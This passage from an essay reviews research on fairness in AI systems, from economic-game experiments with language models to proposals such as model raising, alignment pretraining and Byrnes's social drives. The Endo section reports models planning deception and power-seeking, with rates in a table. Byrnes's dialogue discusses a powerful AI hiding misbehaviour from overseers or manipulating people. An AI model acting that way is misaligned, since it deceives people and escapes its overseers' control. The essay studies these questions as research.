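People punished more as the division became more unequal, and less as punishing required more points. The models behaved more as if they were following a rule. Their punishment rose sharply between a 15:15 split and a 16:14 split, then stayed high as the inequality increased. The number of points required also affected them less, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when that number was higher. Again, the points were worth nothing to the models, which could explain why they spent them so freely.

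Liu and colleagues also asked participants to rate how pleasant and intense their feelings were, on scales from −100 to 100. Most models gave more negative ratings after unfair divisions than people did, and more negative ratings usually went with more punishment. Asking for the ratings increased punishment, and this effect was larger in three models than in people. The researchers conclude that something like emotion guides the models' decisions.

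A simpler explanation is that a model's rating becomes part of the text it uses to produce its next answer. After writing a strongly negative number, it may punish because that is the natural continuation. The experiment shows that the ratings influence the choice, but not that they reflect a feeling. GPT-3.5 gave negative ratings even after fair divisions.

### Unfair offers and induced emotions

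*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether emotions change how models respond to unfair offers. In experiments with people, sadness and disgust make responders reject more unfair ultimatum offers. The researchers tried to produce these emotions in Qwen3, a small model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They either told it to act as someone with a particular emotion or added a pattern associated with that emotion to its internal activity.

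Qwen3 rejected more unfair offers when researchers induced sadness or disgust, as people do, and gave away more in the dictator game when they induced sadness. These changes resemble a human response, but the model could have learned from text how sad or disgusted people behave. This is especially likely when the emotion was induced by giving the model an emotional role. Across the study's tasks, models given such a role often calmly worked out what a person with that emotion would do, and then exaggerated it. Changing the models' internal activity instead made their reasoning more emotional in tone, but the effects were generally smaller and less reliable.

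### Internal features linked to giving

Researchers can also look inside a model to find what produces its choices. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model gave away 46.4% on average when it played the dictator game without a persona. It gave 49.1% when told that it was generous and 22.1% when told that it was selfish.

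The team compared the model's internal activity under the generous and selfish instructions. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activity into many simpler patterns called features, and picked the 2,048 features that differed most. Some of these promoted words such as "split" and "equal", and others "zero" and "minimal".

They then kept the instructions the same but replaced some features' values from the generous condition with those from the selfish one. When they did this to features that were more active in multi-step reasoning tasks than in quick judgements, giving fell by 10.3 percentage points. It fell by 1 point when they changed features associated with quick judgements, and by 0.6 points when they changed a random set of comparable size.

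The researchers also combined the differences into a single adjustment that could make the model more generous or more selfish. It affected games that they hadn't used to find it. In the trust game, where an investor gives money to someone who may return some of it, the model normally invested 16.4%. Adjusting it toward generosity raised this to 43.2%, and adjusting it toward selfishness lowered it to 2.8%. Offers and minimum acceptable offers in the ultimatum game also rose and fell with the adjustment, but answers to three reasoning puzzles hardly changed.

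The model's giving therefore depends partly on internal features that also affect other social decisions, so it isn't just repeating a memorised answer to the dictator game. But the features were derived by contrasting generous and selfish characters. They may represent the sort of person the model is portraying, in which case changing them would only change the character it plays.

### The effect of reasoning and assistant training

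If more capability brought more fairness, models that reason before answering might be fairer than those that don't. DeepSeek's R1 and V3 are a useful comparison because they were developed from the same underlying model, and R1 is the reasoning model. Liu and colleagues report that the two reasoning models they tested were more sensitive to the cost of punishment than the other two, and in this way more like people. However, R1 and V3 resembled people about equally in how their emotional ratings related to punishment (correlations of 0.62 and 0.63), and R1 still punished much more often than people did. Reasoning apparently made the models better at weighing costs without making them fairer.

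Tak and colleagues found that reasoning made models more consistent in their preferences and led them to choose the gamble or sure payment with the highest expected value. A responder who applied this approach to the ultimatum game would accept every positive offer. They showed this effect only for gambles, but it is a reason to doubt that better reasoning always leads to fairer choices. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' results point the other way, because most of Llama's fairness-related features were also active in multi-step reasoning.

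Assistant training is another possible cause of the models' generosity. A model trained only to predict text should reproduce a range of human answers, including those of people who keep everything. Assistant training then rewards answers that people approve of, and they are likely to approve of an equal split. In another result, Qwen3 gave a lower price for selling an object than for buying it, the opposite of what people do. Tak and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful may have made it less likely to favour itself.

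All eight models in *Benevolent Dictators* had been through assistant training, as had the version of Llama that Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined. Comparing this version with the original Llama-3.1-8B in the same game would help separate the two causes. The original model continues text instead of following instructions, so researchers could show it a record of an experiment and let it fill in the next amount. If its answers varied as much as people's and averaged about 28%, while the assistant version mostly gave half, assistant training would explain the difference.

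### The problem with human text

Even that comparison couldn't show whether general intelligence leads to fairness, because both versions learned from human text. People have written about fairness in laws, novels and advice columns, and have published thousands of pages on the ultimatum and dictator games. A model asked to divide $10 with another participant may be able to identify the experiment and describe both what people usually do and what they consider admirable.

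Liu and colleagues asked for numerical ratings partly to stop models from repeating memorised phrases about emotions. This makes it harder to copy a particular sentence, but a model can still use what it has learned from text about greed and punishment. Selfish answers would be equally hard to interpret, because a model could have learned from textbooks that a rational responder accepts any positive offer.

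Because the models rely on human text, their fairness can't show what an intelligent system would value without human influence. This reliance doesn't make their fairness fake, since children also learn about fairness from other people.

### A test without human examples

A better test would combine the independence of reward-trained agents with much greater intelligence. It could work like this:

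1. **Train without human examples.** Agents learn from scratch in a complex simulated world, with no human text or recordings. They earn rewards only for their own resources, and training continues until they can plan and solve unfamiliar problems.
2. **Let them bargain.** Some agents deal with partners who can refuse or leave, and others don't. They can divide resources in many ways, so an equal split isn't one of only three options.
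3. **Stop the training.** Otherwise, the rewards for selfishness in the final test could remove whatever concern for fairness the agents have developed.
4. **Check their understanding.** Each agent meets a partner who can't refuse, retaliate or tell anyone. The researchers confirm that the agent correctly predicts it would lose nothing by keeping everything.
5. **Offer a costly choice.** The agent divides something it can use. In some rounds, an unequal division would give the partner more at no cost to the agent, which helps to distinguish a preference for equality from general kindness.

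If highly capable agents with different designs regularly gave something up for equality, and less capable ones didn't, that would be strong evidence that fairness comes with general intelligence. If the only agents that shared were those with experience of bargaining, and they shared less the better they understood that a new partner was powerless, their fairness would look like a habit that had once benefited them. If the most capable agents kept everything, that would support the view that they need suitable drives or human influence to care about fairness.

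The first step is difficult because today's most capable general systems learned much of what they know from human text. Researchers could instead remove discussions of fairness from a language model's training text and see whether its choices change. But deleting the word "fair" would leave stories in which children take turns and workers demand their wages, and deleting those too would remove much of what the model needs to understand people. It would be more practical to train several models, removing a different amount of this material from each. If the models with more removed shared less but were equally good at other tasks, their fairness would probably have come from the text.

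## Proposals to raise AI systems to be fair

Developers could try to teach an AI system fairness, whether or not intelligence would produce fairness by itself. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested building a program like a child's mind and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) recounts that Turing saw an adult mind as the product of its initial state, education and other experience. He expected rewards and punishments to be only part of the education, and thought the teacher might not understand what was happening inside the machine.

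The disagreement about where fairness comes from is largely about how much must already be built into a machine before education could make it care about fairness.

### Model raising

Developers usually train a language model to be an assistant only after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) compare this to "putting lipstick on a pig", because the model acquires most of its abilities before anyone tries to give it values. They think this is why people can so easily get assistants to misbehave. Their essay, *From Model Training to Model Raising*, which Communications of the ACM published in 2026, proposes rewriting the pretraining text so that the model develops values along with knowledge, from the first token onwards.

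Ordinary pretraining text comes from many authors, and a model can learn to imitate any of them. Aydin and colleagues propose presenting all of it through a single narrator. Instead of training on the text of *Moby Dick* alone, the model would train on a passage in which the narrator mentions reading *Moby Dick* today and then quotes it. They hope the model would develop a default "I" that its values could attach to.

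The narrator would also learn facts through experience. For example, a kind grandfather might explain forestry and talk about caring for the land, whereas today's models read an encyclopedia entry. Elsewhere, the narrator would talk with teachers, friends and family. The text would progress from simple to difficult material. For honesty, Aydin and colleagues suggest starting with definitions, then covering historical cases of corruption, and ending with dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law. A similar course on fairness might start with children sharing a cake and end with hospitals allocating scarce organs.

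This differs from a real childhood because the conversations are scripts, and the model only learns to predict what the narrator says next. A girl who takes most of a cake has to deal with her friend's disappointment, but nothing the model does changes what happens in the script. If children need to experience the results of their own choices to learn fairness, reading about a narrator's choices may not be enough to teach a model.

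The lessons could also teach the wrong motive. In one sample conversation, the grandfather explains that people will be kind to you if you are kind to them. That is a reason for instrumental fairness, and it doesn't apply to someone who can't return the kindness. To encourage intrinsic fairness, the text would need stories in which people are right to share with the powerless even though they gain nothing by it.

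Aydin and colleagues expect existing language models to do the rewriting, because there is far too much text for people to do it. The new model would then absorb the older one's values in a form that is harder to remove. But it could also absorb the older model's mistakes, such as sharing more generously when a currency is called "BTC" than when it is called "Bitcoin".

Someone also has to choose which values the model learns. Aydin and colleagues point out that children can become decent people without learning an explicit code, so developers may not need to write one. However, a training story about two fruit pickers has to end with some division of the money. If most of the stories end with equal shares, the model will learn a different standard than if most end with the harder worker getting more.

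The essay reports no experiments. Other researchers have since tested parts of the proposal, and some have tried to improve models' values after pretraining, a stage that Aydin and colleagues consider too late.

### Training towards Kohlberg's highest stage

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg divided moral development into six stages. People at stage 1 reason about avoiding punishment, those at stage 3 about winning approval, and those at stage 4 about obeying laws. At stage 6 they reason from universal principles such as justice and human dignity. In *Vertical Moral Growth for Robust Alignment*, Endo tried to bring already trained language models to stage 6.

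GPT-4o wrote 50 moral dilemmas, and an expert checked them. A model then answered each dilemma, rated its own answer on Kohlberg's scale of moral development, and rewrote it to fit stage 6, the highest. Endo trained the models first to produce the rewritten answers and then to prefer them to their original ones.

To measure the effect on moral reasoning, two experts scored the models' answers to 20 new dilemmas. To measure the effect on behaviour, Endo gave the models 40 prompts with goals such as gaining power or eliminating human interference, and told them they could use deception. Reviewers counted an answer as deceptive if the model went along with the request and planned to deceive or manipulate someone.

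| Model | Average stage before training | Average stage after training | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, tested in Japanese | 4.7 | 6.0 | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o, tested in English | 4.9 | 6.0 | 22.5% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 5.1 | 5.6 | 87.5% |
| Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | 5.0 | 5.8 | 75% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 4.8 | 5.7 | 37.5% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 4.5 | 5.8 | 50% |

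GPT-4o improved a lot. It had given deceptive answers to 62.5% of the prompts in Japanese and 45% in English. The Llama models remained highly deceptive. Deceptive answers rose from 9 to 15 for the larger Qwen model, which could be due to chance, and from 16 to 20 for the smaller one. The Qwen models often justified their plans with the language of universal ethics. One of them stressed respect for all life at the start of a plan for gaining as much influence as possible.

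Every model learned to write like someone at stage 6, but only GPT-4o became clearly less deceptive. This counts against the idea that teaching a system to reason well about morality is enough to make it act morally. Endo suspects that the training changed the other models too little. In Llama and Qwen, it adjusted relatively few added parameters, while OpenAI's training service probably changed GPT-4o more thoroughly. The study can't rule out other differences between the models as the cause. The prompts also permitted deception, so some deceptive answers may reflect obedience more than bad values.

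Justice and fairness were among the principles in the training answers, but Endo did not measure fairness. A model that refuses to deceive people might still keep most of the money in a dictator game.

### Putting values into pretraining

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) tested whether values take hold better when models learn them earlier in training. The team includes three of the people who proposed model raising. They wrote a constitution for an AI system, with 35 articles on subjects such as privacy, honesty and fairness. A separate language model then added short first-person comments based on the constitution to about a tenth of the pretraining documents. The team trained some models with these comments throughout pretraining, some with them only at the end, and others without them. All the models then had the same assistant training.

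The clearest results come from models with 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. On a multiple-choice test of the constitution, the model that had seen comments throughout pretraining chose the right action 66.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for a model that had never seen them. Random guessing would score 25%. In moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, the first model also chose a risky action, such as deceiving someone, about 18 percentage points less often. Comments that came only at the end of pretraining made little difference to either result.

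The experiment covers only part of what Aydin and colleagues proposed:

| Part of model raising | What Minder and colleagues tested |
|---|---|
| First-person text | First-person comments worked better than third-person ones on the constitution test, in a smaller model |
| Knowledge as lived experience | Not tested, because the comments respond to a document without turning it into a story |
| Simulated social interaction | Not tested |
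| Ordered curriculum | Not tested |
| Values from the first token | Early comments changed the larger models' values more than late ones did |

Fairness was one of many values in this study. The constitution's article on fairness calls for equitable treatment and impartial judgement, and prohibits favouritism and double standards. It doesn't specify which of equality, merit and need should take priority. The multiple-choice test averages about 19 questions per article, but its main scores combine all the articles.

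The dilemmas are a more direct measure. Minder and colleagues used the models' choices to rank 16 values. Truthfulness and justice ranked highest for the models that had seen comments throughout pretraining, while learning and creativity ranked highest for the others. But "justice" in this ranking includes following established rules, and the models didn't have to give anything up, because the researchers only compared the probabilities each model assigned to two written actions. In versions with 1.7 billion parameters, justice ranked between ninth and twelfth for every model, so early comments don't always have this effect.

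The advantage in the dilemmas appeared only when the assistant training used answers in the same style as the comments. Further training on chemistry texts weakened the values of all the models, although those with early comments kept their advantage. Mixing in a small number of safety examples largely restored those values.

#### Stories about well-behaved AI systems

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents about AI systems, rather than comments, to the training text of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The documents made up about 1% of that text. They included news articles, lectures and science fiction, and showed AI systems making good choices when a lot was at stake.

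The researchers then asked the model to choose between two actions, one of which its developers would not want. It chose the unwanted action 45% of the time with ordinary pretraining and 9% of the time with the added documents. The rate fell almost as much, from 40% to 6%, on questions that the documents hadn't been written to match. Stories about badly behaved AI systems made the model slightly more likely to choose the unwanted action. After assistant training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model still chose the unwanted action 34% of the time without the added documents, compared with 9% with them.

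In this experiment, adding documents only in the last tenth of pretraining produced most of the benefit. That seems to conflict with Minder and colleagues' finding that comments added late had little effect on a model's values. One possible reason is that Tice and colleagues' documents showed AI systems facing the same kinds of choice as in the test, while the comments had to influence choices of a very different kind. The two studies also used different tests and models of different sizes, so we can't yet say how early in training lessons about fairness would need to start.

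Tice and colleagues asked about deception, seeking power and similar dangers, but not about dividing benefits. Researchers could test fairness with the same design by adding documents in which AI systems share fairly even though they end up with less. They could then give the model limited computing time to divide with another agent that can't object, and reward the model only for its own results. Sharing would make the model's own task harder, so its choice would be better evidence of fairness than an answer about imaginary money.

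#### What developers publish

Developers have partly described how they shape a model's character. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and Minder and colleagues based their own constitution closely on it. In constitutional AI, a model uses written principles to criticise and revise answers, and developers then train a model on the results.

Researchers at Anthropic have also proposed the persona selection model. As Minder and colleagues summarize it, this theory holds that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that assistant training selects and refines one of them. If so, the assistant's sense of fairness would come mostly from characters in human text. Neither this theory nor a constitution, which sets out the values a developer wants, measures whether a model is fair.

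### Values that people can check

Drechsler and Plump object that model raising gives people no way to check which values a model has learned. They propose adding a separate program that compares possible actions using explicit rules. Each rule has a priority, and the program chooses between two actions using the highest-priority rule on which they differ. In their example, telling an attacker where someone is would endanger a life, while lying would break a rule about truthfulness. Protecting life has priority 100 and truthfulness 50, so the program selects the lie. The program rejects any action that breaks a strict rule, such as the one against discrimination, whenever another action breaks none.

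People can inspect these rules and change them, but the program depends on something else to recognise discrimination or manipulation in a real situation. It also can't supply a standard missing from its rules. If a landowner and a labourer freely agreed on an 8:2 split, this would break none of the sample rules, and neither would 5:5, so the program would report that it can't decide. Drechsler and Plump regard such reports as useful because they show people where to add a rule. Their paper gives worked examples of the program's decisions but no measurements of fairness in a trained model.

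### The Detached Lever objection

Yudkowsky argued against raising AI systems like children long before anyone proposed model raising. His essay *Detached Lever Fallacy* takes its name from a science-fiction story about a captured alien ship that can fly straight through asteroids. The captain takes the lever that controls this ability back to his own ship. His ship can then fly through asteroids too, though a real lever would do nothing without the machinery it was connected to.

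Yudkowsky thinks people make the captain's mistake when they suggest giving an AI system loving parents. What parents do is visible and varies between families, so it seems to explain how children turn out. We easily forget the machinery in a child's brain that responds to parents, because it is hidden and much the same in everyone.

He compares upbringing to cold weather. An animal that grows a thick coat only when it is cold needs more genetic machinery than one that always has a thick coat, because it must also detect the cold and grow fur in response. A careless observer might still think that the cold makes the fur and genes play no part. A child who becomes kind when people are kind to it similarly needs some way to recognise kindness and a tendency to return it. Natural selection could have favoured this tendency because returning kindness for kindness and hostility for hostility often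 works well among people who meet repeatedly. A lizard has no such machinery, so a human education wouldn't give it human culture.

People can also respond to their upbringing in ways that don't resemble it. Children who grow up hearing a mixture of fragments from different languages develop a new language with a full grammar that nobody taught them. Many people whose parents abused them treat their own children well, and unconditional kindness can spoil a child. Raising an AI system exactly as good parents raise a child might therefore have unexpected results if the system responds differently than a child would.

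Yudkowsky says that a machine that only wanted to make paperclips would still want only that after a loving childhood. It might learn exactly what its parents considered fair, but it would have no reason to adopt their view. Its designers would have to build in a tendency to respond to kindness by becoming kind. He thinks it would be easier to build a system that is nice however people treat it, just as growing fur all the time takes less machinery than growing it only in cold weather. He also doubts that anyone would want to copy the whole human response to upbringing, which includes resenting low status and misbehaving to test limits.

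This is a strong argument against relying on kind treatment alone, but it leaves open how many built-in mechanisms a system needs. A general learner may not require a separate one for each thing it learns. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a program that can multiply any two numbers is simpler than one that can multiply every pair except 6 and 13. If children learn fairness with general abilities and a few simple rewards, designers might have to build in much less than the comparison with fur suggests.

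#### Hanson's question

The economist Robin Hanson agreed that treating an AI program like a human child isn't enough, but he asked whether a "grown" program would still depend on the environment in which it was "raised". Yudkowsky replied that it would, in whatever way its programmers had made it depend.

If this answer is right, model raising could still work if developers can find out how a system responds to its lessons. They have to do this by experiment because they don't write a language model's responses line by line. Results so far show that the same lesson can affect models very differently. Endo's training made GPT-4o much less deceptive, but not Llama or Qwen.

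### What human text might supply

Yudkowsky had in mind a "little AI of unspecified internal source code". But a language model has learned from text by people who had human drives and childhoods. To predict that text well, it has to learn how people typically respond to gifts, insults and unfair shares. So before anyone tries to raise it, it may already have some of the machinery that a child gets from its genes, at least in the sense that it can produce characters who respond as people do.

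Minder and colleagues' experiment shows how text can prepare a model for later training. At the end of pretraining, the 3-billion-parameter model that had seen comments throughout scored only about 3 percentage points higher on the constitution test than the one that had seen none. After identical assistant training, the gap was more than 11 points. The questions were asked differently in the two tests, so the models' absolute scores aren't comparable, but the gap apparently grew. As Yudkowsky would expect, the effect of the assistant training depended on what the model already contained, though in this case that had come from training text.

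Human text may give a system only the ability to portray a fair person. It also contains many cheats and tyrants, and Llama gave away much less in the dictator game when researchers told it that it was selfish. On the persona selection model, raising a system means making one character much more likely than the others. Nobody knows whether a fair character would remain the most likely one if further training rewarded unfairness. Minder and colleagues point out that developers now train models extensively by trial and error after pretraining, and that this can weaken a model's values. A system that learned only by trial and error, without human text, would not have these characters at all, so Yudkowsky's objection applies to it in full.

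### Human-like drives in the reward function

Byrnes would put some of the human drives that AI systems lack into their reward function. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines that someone has discovered how to build an AI system that learns the way the human brain does. He assumes that the first version is ruthless and will lie or cheat whenever this increases its reward. Its programmers can choose the reward function, so he asks which human drives they should copy into it.

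He would give an AI system two of the four social rewards in his theory of human drives, sympathy reward and approval reward. He would leave out schadenfreude reward and provocation reward, which people feel towards enemies. He also sees no reason to give an AI system bloodlust, teenage angst or a desire for status.

Sympathy would be dangerous by itself, because a powerful system that only wanted people to feel pleasure might strap them down and give them heroin. Byrnes hopes that a second drive, approval reward, would restrain such a system. He thinks this drive leads humans to take pride in being honest and helpful and to respect what other people want. The two drives would have to be balanced, and he doesn't know what the right balance is.

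Byrnes mentions fairness only in passing, but his choice of drives for an AI system would probably affect it. In his theory, people get angry about a small share because they come to see the person who took too much as an enemy. Without the hostile drives, an AI system might share willingly and not mind when others took advantage of it. That could be a good trait in an assistant, since it would be less likely to resent its users. But a system that negotiated for someone else would need another reason to refuse bad offers. It might decide by calculation, as in Yudkowsky's probabilistic rejection rule.

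#### How programmers might do it

The system would first need concepts of human emotions that the reward function could recognise. It might form them by having similar emotions itself. Alternatively, it could learn them by watching many videos of people, and researchers could then look for them inside the system.

The AI system would also have to apply these concepts to the right beings. People seem to have innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of moving, and programmers could build similar ones. A system whose concern was too narrow might care as little about people as people do about bacteria, while one whose concern was too broad might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

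Finally, thoughts about people's feelings would have to produce rewards. Byrnes suggests that the system could develop sympathy just by watching videos, but would have to talk with real people to learn from their approval. Programmers could choose whose approval counted.

The system might learn to seem fair instead of being fair. Byrnes expects a system that seeks approval to learn the appearance first, because people react to how someone comes across. He prefers that pride grow out of something the learner already enjoys. For example, someone who hates feeling confused may come to admire people who explain things clearly and honestly, and then take pride in doing the same.

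Fairness has no obvious equivalent. Byrnes suggests that people come to value compassion in themselves partly because they have learned to enjoy compassionate company. People might come to value fairness in a similar way, after benefiting from partners who share. But a system that needed nothing from anyone would have few such experiences.

#### When nobody can catch it

People usually risk getting caught when they break norms, but a very powerful AI system might face no such risk. Byrnes discusses this problem in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

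The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines someone finding out and feels ashamed. This restrains him because he really could get caught. A far more intelligent system could make plans that were practically impossible to discover, so the thought of getting caught would no longer restrain it. If it still wanted admiration, it might brainwash people into admiring it. On this view, approval reward produces cooperation only among individuals with roughly equal power.

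The optimist replies that people also care about approval they can never receive. Someone can try to live up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon character, and nobody can brainwash a cartoon character into approving of them. Byrnes also worries about getting caught in a lie that the other person wouldn't mind, but hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public when he is confident that he is right. If he mainly feared disapproval, the public disagreement should worry him more than the lie. He cares most about being an honest person. A system that merely feared getting caught would wait until it had a safe plan for misbehaving.

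The pessimist answers that such pride may depend on occasional contact with reality, because people who live in isolation or have unchecked power often behave worse over time. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who in Byrnes's view stayed sane and humble through 30 years of great power in Singapore, and suggests that designers might be able to make an AI system less dependent on such contact. The pessimist doubts this. If the system keeps learning from people's reactions, it may eventually find ways to get good reactions without deserving them. If it stops, what it learned earlier may no longer fit as the world and its own understanding change.

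Byrnes concludes that some motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in certain kinds of mind and not automatically. The example of honesty is encouraging for fairness, because a person might also take pride in sharing when nobody would know. But his evidence is mostly introspection and examples of human behaviour. Even the most powerful humans have grown up among equals and still depend on others, so they can't show what a system without those limits would do. Nobody has built the kind of system he describes, so its fairness is untested.

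### What each proposal assumes

The proposals place the source of fairness in different parts of Turing's scheme, and each could fail for a different reason.

| Proposal | What it assumes about fairness | What happens if the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model raising and early value training | A learner can absorb it from text if the lessons start early enough | The system portrays a fair character but drops it when unfairness pays |
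| Training towards Kohlberg's stage 6 | Learning to reason from principles changes what a system does | The system uses principles to justify what it was going to do anyway |
| Drechsler and Plump's rules | People can write down what is fair, and a system can recognise when a rule applies | The rules don't cover the case, or the system misjudges the situation |
| Byrnes's social drives | It grows from simpler drives through experience with people | The system learns to win approval, or cares about the wrong beings |

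Drechsler and Plump's proposal assumes the least about motivation, because its rules could restrict a system that didn't care about fairness. It also requires the most agreement among people in advance. Endo's method depends on a link between moral reasoning and motivation, and externalists deny that every mind has this link. Model raising fits best with the view that children learn fairness through general learning. It might still work if human fairness depends on inherited drives, since the people who wrote the training text had those drives, but the model would then be copying what the drives produced without having them.

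Byrnes accepts Yudkowsky's point that lessons only work on a learner with suitable built-in drives, but he proposes that a reward function could supply those drives instead of human genes. Designers would need to know which drives matter, and Byrnes hasn't worked out how those drives lead to fairness even in people.

Researchers could compare these assumptions by raising two groups of artificial agents in the same simulated community, without human text. Both groups would depend on others, make their own choices and experience the results, but only one would have rewards for sympathy and approval. The researchers would then stop training and let each agent divide something valuable with a stranger who had no power over it. If both groups shared, general learning and a social upbringing would be enough to produce sharing. If only the agents with social rewards shared, that would support Byrnes's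 view. If neither group did, the agents might lack some other human drive, or their upbringing might have left out something children get from theirs.
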